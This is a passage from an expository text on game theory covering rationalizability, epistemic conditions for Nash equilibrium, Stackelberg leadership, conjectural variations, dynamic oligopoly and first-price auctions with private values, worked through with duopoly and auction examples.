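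In practice, the inputs are hard to establish. The error must stay below ε for every strategy player 1 might choose, including those it has never tried against this opponent. L2 describes the true replies, which were known exactly in the simulation, but a real player 1 would have to estimate them too.

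## Judging whether players would choose such a pair

The profit functions in the standard duopoly determine that (30, 30) is its only equilibrium. Whether the two firms would each produce 30 also depends on their beliefs, because each firm chooses before seeing its rival's output and can respond only to what it believes that output will be. Rational firms might reach the equilibrium by chance, but they can count on reaching it only if something makes their beliefs correct.

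Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argues that rationality alone does not ensure that players choose an equilibrium pair. In his view, a choice is rational if a consistent set of beliefs can justify it, even if it turns out badly. He and, independently, Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, worked out which strategies meet this weaker condition.

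### Applying the reaction correspondences to sets

A strategy is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination. The first round starts with all the strategies of both players and keeps only those that are best replies to some belief about the other player's strategies. A belief may put all its weight on one strategy or spread it over several. Each later round applies the same test to the remaining strategies, with beliefs limited to the other player's remaining strategies, until a round eliminates nothing.

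Battigalli (2023), in *Rationalizability*, carries this out for a general duopoly. With the numbers of the standard duopoly, the sets shrink as follows:

| Round | Outputs that remain | What the round assumes about a firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 45 | It is rational |
| 2 | 22.5 to 45 | It also believes that its rival is rational |
| 3 | 22.5 to 33.75 | It also believes that its rival believes this of it |
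| 4 | 28.125 to 33.75 | One more level of the same kind |

No output above 45 is ever a best reply, because 45 is what a monopolist would produce. A firm that understands this about its rival expects an output of at most 45, and so produces at least 22.5, the best reply to 45. A firm that expects at least 22.5 from its rival produces at most 33.75. Each round halves the range, and only 30 remains after all rounds. In this game the equilibrium therefore follows from rationality and beliefs about rationality, without assuming that the firms guess correctly. Narrowing the range to less than one unit takes seven rounds. Bernheim proves that enough levels of reasoning always bring players close to rationalizable strategies, but he doubts that real people go that far.

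The table considers only beliefs that name a single output. Battigalli (2026), in *Nice Games*, points out that such beliefs are enough when each strategy is a number from an interval and each payoff is strictly quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. In games with a few separate actions, uncertain beliefs can matter, as in this example from Sandholm (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory and Information Economics*:

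| | L | C | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| D | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| M | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |

Q is not a best reply to T, M or D, but it is rationalizable because a player 2 who thinks T and M are equally likely expects 2 from Q and 1.5 from L or C. Player 2 still never uses Q in an equilibrium. Player 2 can be unsure whether player 1 has chosen T or M, but an equilibrium requires player 2's belief to match player 1's actual strategy. Player 1 would never mix T and M, because D earns more whenever T and M earn the same.

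In the coordination game, where both players get 2 for choosing the first action together and 1 for choosing the second together, the procedure removes no actions. Each action is a best reply to itself, so even the pairs that give both players 0 consist of rationalizable actions.

Even a game with only one equilibrium may have many rationalizable pairs. In another of Sandholm's examples, the only equilibrium is (X, x):

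| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Y | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 7 |
| Z | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 7, 0 |

Player 1 may choose Y expecting y. Player 2 would choose y expecting Z, player 1 would choose Z expecting z, and player 2 would choose z expecting Y. Every belief in this circle is justified, though at least one player must turn out to be wrong. Bernheim built a similar game and noticed that two players who try to outguess each other in this way average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they get in equilibrium. The higher average is a weaker reason to play this way than it seems, because X earns 5 against someone who picks y or z at random.

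### What could make beliefs agree

If several strategies are consistent with rationality, something else has to align the players' beliefs. Bernheim accepts that an agreement before the game can do this, since players who have agreed on an equilibrium have no reason to break the agreement. Talk alone may not be enough, though. Sandholm gives an example by Robert Aumann in which each player either takes a risk or plays safe. Each gets 9 if both take the risk and 7 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both matching pairs are equilibria. But each player wants the other to take the risk, whatever they plan to do themselves, so a promise to take it doesn't show that a player will.

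Shared habits may also lead players to such a pair. In an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, two people must meet in New York without having arranged a place. According to Bernheim, natives usually manage to meet each other by going to Grand Central Station, and tourists by going to the Empire State Building. A native who has to meet a tourist has no obvious choice, even if each knows the other's habit.

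### When elimination and repeated replies agree

If firm 1 starts at zero and the firms reply to each other in turn, they choose 0, 45, 22.5, 33.75 and 28.125, which are also the ends of the shrinking sets in the duopoly. The general link goes back to Moulin's *Dominance Solvability and Cournot Stability* (1984). Börgers and Janssen use it in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games* (1995) to show that, in the Cournot markets they study, each firm has a single rationalizable output exactly when repeated best replies converge to the equilibrium from every starting point.

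If only one pair of strategies survives elimination, replies must converge to it. This holds very widely because, as Bernheim observes, players who have replied to each other k times must be using strategies that survive k rounds of elimination. The converse is easy to see in the duopoly, where the ends of the sets of surviving strategies are themselves a sequence of replies. If every sequence of replies converges to 30, the ends close in on 30 too.

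Stability therefore also matters in a game that people play once, although it looked like a matter of trial and error. In the duopoly with falling marginal cost, the equilibria are (20, 20), (45, 0) and (0, 45). Every output from 0 to 45 is a best reply to some output between 0 and 36, so elimination stops after one round. *A Fixed Point Characterization of the Dominance-Solvability of Lattice Games* (2007) proves that under strategic substitutes a single pair survives if and only if the best-reply map, applied twice, has a unique fixed point. With two players and reaction functions, this condition means that the game has only one equilibrium. The same holds under strategic complements.

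If one player's best reply rises where the other's falls, a unique equilibrium is not enough to conclude that players would choose it. In the lottery contest with prizes of 120 and 20, the only equilibrium is (14.7, 2.4), but if the players keep best responding to each other, their choices end in a cycle. Each amount in the cycle is a best reply to one of the other player's amounts in the cycle, so all of them are rationalizable.

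With three firms in the standard market, a unique equilibrium is again little guide to what rational firms will do. A firm that expects each rival to produce 45 does best to produce nothing, and one that expects its rivals to produce nothing does best to produce 45. Bernheim and Battigalli both conclude that every output from 0 to 45 is rationalizable.

### What two players would have to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) ask what knowledge would guarantee an equilibrium. If both players are rational and each knows what the other will choose, their choices form an equilibrium by definition. Players seldom know that much, so the theorem for two players concerns their conjectures, the probability distributions they hold over each other's actions. If both players know both payoff functions, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures,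 then the conjectures form an equilibrium.

Let p be player 2's conjecture about player 1, and let q be player 1's conjecture about player 2. If an action of player 1 has positive probability under p, player 2 thinks that player 1 might choose it. Player 2 also knows player 1's payoffs, that player 1 holds the conjecture q, and that player 1 is rational, so the action must be a best reply to q. By the same reasoning, every action with positive probability under q is a best reply to p. The pair (p, q) therefore satisfies the best-response condition and is an equilibrium.

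Player 1 need not know that player 2 knows any of this. For two players, one level of knowledge is enough, and "know" only has to mean "assign probability 1". Many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger in earlier work, had assumed that equilibrium needs common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Whether players would choose such a pair depends mostly on the assumption about conjectures. In the coordination game, knowing that the other player is rational rules out nothing, and which equilibrium results depends only on the players' conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how one player might know the other's conjecture. A car buyer may know the statistics a salesman uses to judge how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her. They add that they don't want to make too much of this example.

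The theorem is also about beliefs, not actions. In matching pennies, each player may think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, yet both may show heads. In a 1991 passage that Sandholm quotes, the economist Ariel Rubinstein objected that a mixed equilibrium interpreted this way gives no prediction of how often players choose each action.

With three players, the same knowledge is not enough, because two players may disagree about the third, and a player may think the other two players' choices are connected. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between two options. One pays him 2 for certain, and the other pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so Matt takes the certain 2. But suppose private information leads Matt to think the coins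 will match with probability 3/4, although he still thinks each coin is equally likely to show either side. The other option is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players are rational, know each other's conjectures, and agree about how likely each individual action is, yet their conjectures do not form an equilibrium.

Aumann and Brandenburger exclude such cases by assuming that the players' conjectures are common knowledge and that any differences between their probabilities come from differences in information. The problem cannot arise with two players, because a belief about one opponent's actions has the same form as a mixed strategy of that opponent.

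### Equilibrium supports from a different assumption

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, do without knowledge of conjectures and of rationality. They imagine a rule that picks out a set of plausible actions for each player, both in the full game and in every smaller game that results from deleting actions. The rule must satisfy two conditions:

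- **Rationality.** All of a player's plausible actions are best replies to one and the same belief.
- **Inheritance.** Plausible actions remain plausible after implausible ones have been deleted.

Suppose the plausible sets are S for player 1 and T for player 2. If we delete only player 2's implausible actions, the actions in S remain plausible by inheritance. By rationality, they are then all best replies to a single belief q over T. Similarly, if we delete only player 1's implausible actions, the actions in T are all best replies to a single belief p over S. Since p puts positive probability only on actions in S, and q only on actions in T, (p, q) is an equilibrium. In generic games, which exclude the ties that make a game degenerate, S and T are exactly the supports of p and q.

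In matching pennies, the conditions hold only if both sides of both coins are plausible. For example, suppose only heads were plausible for both players. Heads would still have to be plausible for player 2 after player 1's tails is deleted, but player 2 wants the coins to differ and would choose tails.

Brandl and Brandt also show that their conditions are close to Bernheim's. If each plausible action may have its own supporting belief, the largest rule that satisfies inheritance selects the rationalizable actions. Requiring one belief to support all of a player's plausible actions narrows this to equilibrium supports.

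For generic zero-sum games, exactly one rule satisfies both conditions. It selects the supports but leaves the probabilities open, so a player who shows heads nine times out of ten does not violate it. Outside zero-sum games, several rules may qualify, or none. In the coordination game three rules qualify, one for each equilibrium, and the players still have to settle on one. Brandl and Brandt give a game with four rows and three columns for which no rule qualifies. Only row 1 and column 1 are plausible without row 4, and only row 2 and column 2 are plausible without row 3. With rows 3 and 4 both deleted, inheritance makes columns 1 and 2 plausible together, but column 3 earns player 2 more whenever columns 1 and 2 earn the same. The full game nevertheless has a unique equilibrium.

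The argument also requires players to accept inheritance. A player who picks the best reply to an even mixture of the opponent's actions is rational in Brandl and Brandt's sense but violates inheritance. Their result assumes that players share an understanding of how deletions affect what is plausible, instead of assuming that they know each other to be rational. Whether real players have that understanding is an open question.

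### Why anyone would use the exact probabilities

A player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent among all the actions in the support, so has no reason to choose the probabilities that keep the *other* player indifferent. In a zero-sum game, however, a cautious player does have a reason to use the equilibrium mixture, because it guarantees the value of the game whatever the opponent does. This reason can fail outside zero-sum games. If player 1's payoff when both choose the first action of the coordination game rises from 2 to 4, player 1's equilibrium mixture still puts 1/3 on that action and guarantees only 2/3, while putting 1/5 on it would guarantee 4/5.

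John Harsanyi proposed a different answer in 1973. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only that player knows. In Sandholm's version of matching pennies, each player is equally likely to have a slight private preference for heads or for tails, and follows it. Neither player randomises or is indifferent, but each sees the other show heads half the time.

The same idea works for probabilities other than one half. In the coordination game, suppose each player gets a private bonus for the first action, equally likely to be any number from −0.1 to 0.1. If the other player chooses the first action with probability y, its expected payoff is 2y plus the bonus, and the expected payoff of the second action is 1 − y. A player therefore chooses the first action if the bonus is above 1 − 3y. At y = 0.321 this threshold is about 0.036, and a bonus exceeds it with probability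 0.321, so each player's belief about the other is correct. If the bonuses range only from −0.01 to 0.01, the probability is 0.332. As the range shrinks further, the probability approaches 1/3, its value in the mixed equilibrium of the original game.

Harsanyi's argument answers the objection about indifference, but it does not show that players will arrive at a mixed equilibrium. Sandholm notes that the argument works just as well for the unreasonable mixed equilibria of coordination games as for matching pennies. With bonuses of up to 0.1, a player who puts the other's probability at 0.35 instead of 0.321 already chooses the first action three times out of four.

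### Penalty kicks and a card game

A penalty kick in football is close to a zero-sum game with simultaneous choices, because the ball travels too fast for the goalkeeper to wait and see. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 kicks by professionals in 2003. Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is their own left. These are the shares of kicks that scored:

| | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's other side | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's natural side |
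|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims at the other side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kicker aims at the natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

If these rates are the payoffs, the kicker should choose the natural side 61.5% of the time and the goalkeeper should choose it 58.0% of the time. The observed shares were 60.0% for kickers and 57.7% for goalkeepers. At those shares, a kicker could raise the scoring rate by only about 0.1 percentage points by always choosing the better side, and a goalkeeper could lower it by about 0.5 points. Palacios-Huerta also found that players' successive choices were independent, as equilibrium requires.

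Such totals combine kickers of different ability, and each kicker may have a different equilibrium against each goalkeeper. In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose worked out which predictions still hold when kicks are pooled this way, and found that 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues were consistent with them.

Laboratory evidence is less favourable. In 1987 Barry O'Neill designed a game in which each player secretly picks an ace, a two, a three or a joker. Player 1 wins if both pick jokers or if they pick two different number cards. Otherwise player 2 wins. Since there are only two outcomes, attitudes to risk make no difference. If player 2 picks the joker with probability j and the number cards equally often, player 1 wins with probability j by picking the joker and 2(1 − j)/3 by picking a number card. These are equal at j = 0.4. The corresponding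 calculation for player 2 also gives 0.4, and player 1 then wins 40% of the time.

O'Neill had 25 pairs of subjects play 105 rounds each, for a few cents a round. Player 1 won about 41% of the rounds. This is close to the equilibrium rate but is weak evidence for equilibrium play, since player 1 would win 43.75% even if both players picked all four cards equally often. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and rejected equilibrium play. Player 1 picked the joker about 36% of the time, and player 2 about 43%. With 2,625 choices in each role, chance would typically shift these shares by only about one percentage point. Many subjects' choices also depended on what they or their opponents had played in earlier rounds, so an attentive opponent could have partly predicted them.

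The mistakes cost the subjects little. A player 2 who always picked the joker against the average player 1 would have won about 64% of the rounds instead of 59%, a gain of less than a cent per round.

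## When one player moves first or the players take turns

In every equilibrium so far, the players choose without seeing each other's choice. But one firm may build its plant while its rival watches, or two petrol stations may change their prices on different days. The right equilibrium condition for a model depends on what each player can see before choosing and whether a player can still change a choice after the other has seen it.

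If neither player sees the other's choice, both strategies must be best replies in equilibrium. If player 2 sees player 1's choice and player 1 cannot take it back, only player 2's choice has to be a best reply. Player 1, the leader, knows that x will bring the reply R2(x), and so picks the x that maximizes u1(x, R2(x)). The resulting pair of choices is the leader's best point on player 2's reaction curve. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed duopolies of this kind in 1934.

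### A leader in the standard duopoly

Firm 2's best reply to q1 is (90 − q1)/2. If firm 1 leads, its profit is therefore

q1(90 − q1 − (90 − q1)/2) = q1(90 − q1)/2,

which is highest at q1 = 45. Firm 2 replies with 22.5.

| | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice | 30, 30 | 60 | 900 | 900 |
| Firm 1 leads | 45, 22.5 | 52.5 | 1,012.5 | 506.25 |

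Firm 1's output of 45 is not a best reply to firm 2's 22.5. The best reply is 33.75, which would earn firm 1 about 1,139 if firm 2 stayed at 22.5. But firm 2 would see the smaller output and produce about 28.1, leaving firm 1 with about 949. Firm 1 gains from leading only because it cannot cut its output after firm 2 has chosen. If it could, firm 2 would expect the cut, and the only pair at which neither firm would want to change would again be (30, 30).

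Firm 2 must also see firm 1's output clearly. In 1995 Kyle Bagwell considered a follower who sees the leader's choice with a little error, so that any reading could come from any output. If firm 1 is certain to produce a particular amount in equilibrium, firm 2 already knows that amount and attributes any other reading to error. Firm 2's output then does not depend on the reading, so firm 1 has to choose a best reply to it. If neither firm randomises, (30, 30) is the only possible equilibrium outcome, however small the error.

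The mutual best-reply test still applies to the game with a leader, provided that firm 2's strategy is a complete plan with an output for each q1. The plan (90 − q1)/2 and the output 45 are best replies to each other, but so are other pairs. Suppose firm 2 plans to produce 45 if firm 1 produces nothing and 90 if firm 1 produces anything at all. Firm 1 then does best to produce nothing, since any output would sell below cost, and 45 is firm 2's best reply to zero. Firm 2 earns 2,025 by a threat that it would not want to carry out. In 1965 Reinhard Selten ruled out such equilibria with a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which requires the plan to be a best reply after *every* choice the leader could make, including those it never makes.

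Following can be better than leading. In the earlier example of two firms that choose prices for similar products, both charge 60 and earn 1,800 if they choose simultaneously. If firm 1 leads, it charges 62.1, and firm 2 undercuts it at 60.5. Firm 1 earns 1,808 and firm 2 earns 1,865, so each firm would rather follow. Schmidt and Streekstra (2024) study elections with this feature, in which two candidates can announce their policies at any time. Often there is a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the stronger candidate goes first with a policy closer to the status quo. If the candidates must choose simultaneously, the only equilibrium is usually mixed.

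### When the follower has several best replies

With a fixed cost of 400 for each firm that produces, firm 2 can still enter profitably if firm 1 produces 45. Firm 2 then produces 22.5, and firm 1 earns 612.5. But firm 1 can keep firm 2 out by producing more. Against an output of 50, firm 2's best positive output is 20, which exactly covers its fixed cost. Firm 2 therefore has two best replies, 0 and 20. Firm 1 earns 1,600 if firm 2 stays out and 600 if it enters.

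If firm 2 would enter when indifferent, firm 1 has no best choice. Any output slightly above 50 keeps firm 2 out and earns firm 1 almost 1,600, but an output even closer to 50 earns more. An equilibrium therefore exists only if firm 2 plans to stay out at 50. Many models assume that followers break ties in the leader's favour. The assumption matters little here, because firm 1 can get as close to 1,600 as it likes without it.

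The same thing happens when a leader commits to a mixed strategy, meaning that the follower sees the probabilities but not the action drawn. Take this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

T earns player 1 more than B in both columns, so the only equilibrium is (T, L), where each player gets 1. If player 1 commits to B, player 2 replies with R and both get 2. Player 1 can do even better by committing to play T with some probability t. Player 2 prefers R as long as t is below 2/3, and player 1 then gets 2 + t. At t = 2/3 player 2 is indifferent, and player 1 gets 2.67 if player 2 plays R but 0.67 if player 2 plays L.

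Player 2 gets 0.67 at that point, less than in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game. For games where each player has two actions, *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives the exact conditions under which a leader makes the follower worse off than at any Nash equilibrium.

### Comparing the leader's payoff with equilibrium payoffs

In a finite two-player game without special ties, a player who can commit to any mixed strategy never loses by moving first. In any equilibrium (x, y) of the simultaneous game, player 1's payoff is an average over the actions that y uses, so at least one of these actions gives player 1 no less than that average. All of these actions are best replies to x, and player 1 can shift x very slightly to make that one player 2's only best reply. Player 1 then gets at least the equilibrium payoff, or very nearly that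 much.

Some ties survive any such shift, for example if two columns always pay player 2 the same. The leader's payoff then depends on which column player 2 chooses. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), von Stengel and Zamir proved that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which in generic games is a single number. The lower end is at least the player's lowest Nash payoff, and the upper end is at least the player's highest Nash payoff. The same comparison holds for correlated equilibria, in which players can base their actions on private signals from a common source. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), they found that most of these conclusions fail with three or more players.

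The guarantee depends on the leader being able to commit to probabilities. In matching pennies, a leader who must commit to heads or tails always loses, while one who commits to equal probabilities gets the value of the game, zero. In any zero-sum game, the leader can never earn more than the value of the game.

In some games, moving first can greatly increase a player's payoff. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the higher claimant pays the lower one $2. The best reply to any claim above $2 is to claim a dollar less, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. If one traveller leads by committing to $100, the other's best reply is $99, and the leader receives $97 while the other receives $101. *On the commitment value* argues that the leader's best commitment is a more acceptable solution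 to this game than the Nash equilibrium.

### Guessed reactions in a one-shot model

Before game theory, many economists disliked Cournot's assumption that each firm takes its rival's output as given. In 1924 the English statistician Arthur Bowley instead let each firm believe that its rival's output depends on its own. Economists call this approach conjectural variations. If firm 1 in the standard duopoly believes that firm 2 adds λ units for each unit that firm 1 adds, its first-order condition becomes

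90 − 2q1 − q2 − λq1 = 0.

When both firms hold the same conjecture, each produces 90/(3 + λ).

| Conjecture λ | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 75 | 1,012.5 |
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 900 |
| −1/2 | 36 | 48 | 648 |
| −1 | 45 | 30 | 0 |

A suitable λ can thus produce any price from the competitive to the monopoly level. Holt's main criticism in *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis* (1982) is that the theory predicts little until something determines the conjectures, since almost any outcome is an equilibrium for some conjecture.

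Stackelberg had a more basic objection. If both firms believe that they are leading, each produces 45 and expects the other to produce 22.5. Both are wrong, and the price falls to 30. Hollway's *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies* describes a Stackelberg duopoly as a game between a firm with Bowley's conjectures and a firm with Cournot's. The leader can be right about the follower's reaction only because the follower is not trying to lead. Laitner (1980) found more generally that if one firm correctly foresees its rival's reactions, those reactions cannot come from equally rational calculations about the first firm.

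In 1981 Timothy Bresnahan proposed that a firm's conjecture about its rival's reaction should equal the true slope of that reaction, an idea Hollway traces to Wassily Leontief in 1936. If both firms conjecture λ, firm 2's reaction to firm 1's output has slope −1/(2 + λ). Setting this equal to λ gives (λ + 1)² = 0, so λ = −1 and price equals cost. The two reaction curves are then the same line, q1 + q2 = 90, and every pair of outputs on it is an equilibrium.

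Holt tested this prediction with 24 students in 12 pairs. Joint profit was highest at a total output of 12, the Cournot total was 16, and the consistent-conjectures total was 24. Each pair played 13 periods, and 16 of the students then played nine more with new partners. By the final periods, some pairs had colluded. Average and median total output in those periods lay between 14 and 16, and no pair produced more than 21, so none reached the consistent-conjectures total.

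The consistency condition does not give a definite answer in general. *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies Bresnahan's later, generalised definition. Makowski (1987), in *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?*, adds that the reactions in these models depend on an outside agent who does not optimise. The underlying problem is that firms that choose once and simultaneously cannot react. Giocoli (2005) reports in *The escape from conjectural variations* that most economists up to the 1940s rejected the condition for a different reason, because it demanded too much foresight from firms.

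Menezes and Quiggin note that many empirical studies of industries still estimate a conjecture parameter, and they call this unsatisfactory. An estimated λ can measure how far a market's price lies above cost, but a value of −1/2 is not evidence that managers expect rivals to react that way.

### Reaction functions as strategies

If firms do react to each other, the model should include the moves in which they react. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I*, Maskin and Tirole (1988) let two firms take turns forever. Each choice stays in force for two periods, so a firm always responds to a choice that still binds its rival. A strategy is a rule ρ that gives a firm's next choice, possibly at random, for each current choice of its rival. Maskin and Tirole call this rule a dynamic reaction function, and unlike the reaction functions of a one-shot game, it describes actual reactions.

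Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar of profit next period. Write V1(y) for the value of firm 1's present and future profits when it is about to move and firm 2's current choice is y. Write W1(x) for their value when firm 2 is about to move and firm 1's current choice is x. Then

V1(y) = the maximum over x of u1(x, y) + δW1(x),

W1(x) = u1(x, ρ2(x)) + δV1(ρ2(x)),

and ρ1(y) must be an x that attains the maximum. If ρ2 involves chance, W1 is an expected value. Firm 2 has the same conditions with the roles exchanged. When all of them hold, each rule is a best reply to the other from every position the market could be in, and the pair is a Markov perfect equilibrium. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that firms respond only to the rival's current choice and not to older history. A firm loses nothing by ignoring history if its rival ignores it, so the pair remains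 an equilibrium when all other strategies are allowed.

*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III* (Maskin and Tirole, 1987) solves the case where firms choose quantities and demand is linear, as in the standard duopoly. With δ close to 1, ρ is about 43.1 − 0.296q, and outputs settle at about 33.3 each, above the 30 of the one-shot game. Each time a firm moves, it acts as leader for one period and produces a little extra to make its rival cut back. Because both firms do this, each earns about 780 instead of 900.

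### A price that neither firm wants to change

Price competition can turn out the other way. Maskin and Tirole give an example in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, restated here in whole-number units. Customers buy 6 − p units at price p, production costs nothing, and prices are whole numbers from 0 to 6. The cheaper firm serves everyone, and firms with equal prices share the market. Total profit at prices 0 to 6 is 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0, so the monopoly price is 3. In a one-shot game, prices would end up at 0 or 1.

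Both firms use the rule in this table, which also lists the values for δ = 0.9:

| Price p | Reply to a rival charging p | V(p) | W(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 1 or 3, each with probability about 1/2 | 40.5 | 42.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 43 | 36.45 |
| 3 | 3 | 45 | 45 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | 49.5 | 40.5 |

To check the rule, compare u + δW across a firm's possible prices. Against a rival at 3:

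- Staying at 3 gives 4.5 + 0.9 × 45 = 45.
- Cutting to 2 gives 8 + 0.9 × 36.45 = 40.8, because the rival replies with 1.
- Cutting to 1 gives 5 + 0.9 × 42.2 = 43.
- Raising the price to 4 or more, or cutting it to 0, gives 0.9 × 40.5 = 36.45.

So the firm stays at 3. Against a rival at 2, going to 1 gives 43, compared with 40.5 for returning to 3 and 36.8 for matching. Cutting to 1 is therefore the most profitable choice, and the firm gives up nothing to punish its rival. Against a rival at 1, staying gives 2.5 + 0.9 × 42.2 = 40.5, the same as returning to 3. Each firm wants the other to raise its price first, and each stays with probability (5 + δ)/(5δ + 9δ²), which keeps both indifferent between staying and returning to 3. The same check confirms the other rows. This probability exceeds 1 if δ is below 5/9, so less patient firms cannot sustain this equilibrium.

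This is the kinked demand curve that economists had described informally since 1939. A firm that raises its price loses all its customers because its rival does not follow, and a firm that cuts its price soon faces an even lower price from its rival.

With the same δ, a second rule is also a best reply to itself. A firm answers 5 or 6 with 4, and any price from 4 to 1 with the next lower price. At 0, it stays with probability 0.21 and jumps to 5 with probability 0.79. Prices then fall one step at a time and jump back up, as they did among Edgeworth's sellers, although these firms have no capacity limits. A firm about to answer a price of 3 expects 26.3 in this cycle and 45 in the steady equilibrium. Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, reports apparent cycles of this kind in many retail gasoline markets. He also finds them in computed equilibria, even when products differ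 or three firms compete.

Both the steady price and the cycle satisfy the mutual best-reply conditions. Maskin and Tirole prove that when firms are patient and the price steps are small, many steady prices are possible, including some well below the monopoly price. To select one, they assume that firms can renegotiate, which rules out any equilibrium in which, at some price, both firms would prefer to switch to another equilibrium. Among symmetric equilibria, only a steady monopoly price survives. A price war after a deviation must then be short enough that the firms would not agree to abandon it, yet costly enough to deter the deviation.

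Maskin and Tirole also let firms choose when to move, rather than assuming that they take turns. If both set prices at the same time, they earn almost nothing. A firm then does better by staying out of the market for one period and returning while its rival is still committed to a price. Patient firms therefore alternate, and in a symmetric equilibrium each earns at least about a quarter of the monopoly profit.

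## Auctions and bargaining with private information

In the duopoly games, each firm knew its rival's costs. A bidder at an auction usually does not know what the object is worth to the other bidder, and a buyer who haggles does not know the lowest price the seller would take. In 1967 Harsanyi showed how to apply the mutual best-reply test to such games. Each player has a type, which is private information such as the player's own value for the object. Both players know how likely each type is, but each knows only their own actual type. A strategy specifies an action for every type the player might have, and its payoff is an average over both players' types. Two strategies that are best replies to each other form a Bayesian equilibrium, also called a Bayes-Nash equilibrium (Reeves and Wellman, 2012, *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*).

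The coordination game with private bonuses was already a game of this kind, with the bonus as the player's type.

A player can find a best reply one type at a time. The player's average payoff is a sum over the player's own types, and the action for each type affects only that type's term. A function from types to actions is therefore a best reply if it gives every type its best action. If types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on that player's own type and the two actions, the other player's strategy matters only through the distribution of actions it produces. One can then compute that distribution and maximise each type's payoff against it.

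### The first-price auction

Two bidders submit sealed bids for an object, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder's value v is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the other's.

If the rival bids half their value, their bids are spread evenly from 0 to 1/2. A bidder with value v who bids b in this range wins with probability 2b and earns 2b(v − b) on average. This quadratic is zero at b = 0 and b = v, so it peaks halfway between, at v/2. A bid of 1/2 already wins for certain, so bidding more only raises the price. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best response to a rival who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their values.

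A bidder with a value of 0.8, for example, bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and expects to gain 0.32. Bidding 0.5 would win for certain but gain only 0.3, and bidding 0.8 would gain nothing.

### Bidders with different ranges of values

Now let bidder 2's value be equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2, while bidder 1's still runs from 0 to 1. It helps to work with the inverse of each bidding function. Let v1(b) be the value at which bidder 1 bids b, and v2(b) the value at which bidder 2 does. A bid b from bidder 1 wins if bidder 2's value is below v2(b), which has probability v2(b)/2. Bidder 1 therefore maximises (v − b)v2(b)/2, and the derivative is zero when v2′(b)(v − b) = v2(b). Bidder 2's condition has the same form. In equilibrium both must hold at every bid:

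v1′(b)(v2(b) − b) = v1(b)

v2′(b)(v1(b) − b) = v2(b)

Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, solve such pairs of equations for any two uniform distributions. Adding the equations gives (v1v2)′ = [b(v1 + v2)]′. Both values are zero when b is zero, so v1v2 = b(v1 + v2). The highest bid must be the same for both, because a bidder whose highest bid exceeded the other's could lower it and still win. At the highest bid the values are 1 and 2, so 2 = 3b and the highest bid is 2/3. Using v1v2 = b(v1 + v2) to eliminate v2 leaves one equation for v1, and the solution is

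v1(b) = 8b/(4 + 3b²) and v2(b) = 8b/(4 − 3b²).

| Value | Bidder 1's bid | Bidder 2's bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.431 |
| 1.5 | – | 0.568 |
| 2 | – | 0.667 |

Bidder 1 bids more than bidder 2 would at the same value, because bidder 1 faces the stronger rival. The object therefore sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. Bidder 1 has the higher value a quarter of the time but wins a third of the time.

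With a minimum bid, the bidding functions can be straight lines. Suppose bidder 1's value runs from 0 to 3, bidder 2's runs from 3 to 4, and the lowest allowed bid is 2. By Kaplan and Zamir's formulas, bidder 1 bids v/2 + 1 if the value is at least 2, and bidder 2 bids v/2 + 1/2. If bidder 1 bids b, it beats bidder 2 with probability 2b − 4. Bidder 1's expected payoff, (2b − 4)(v − b), is zero at b = 2 and b = v, so the best bid is the midpoint, v/2 + 1. Bidder 2's expected payoff is zero at b = 1 and b = v, so the best bid is again the midpoint, v/2 + 1/2.

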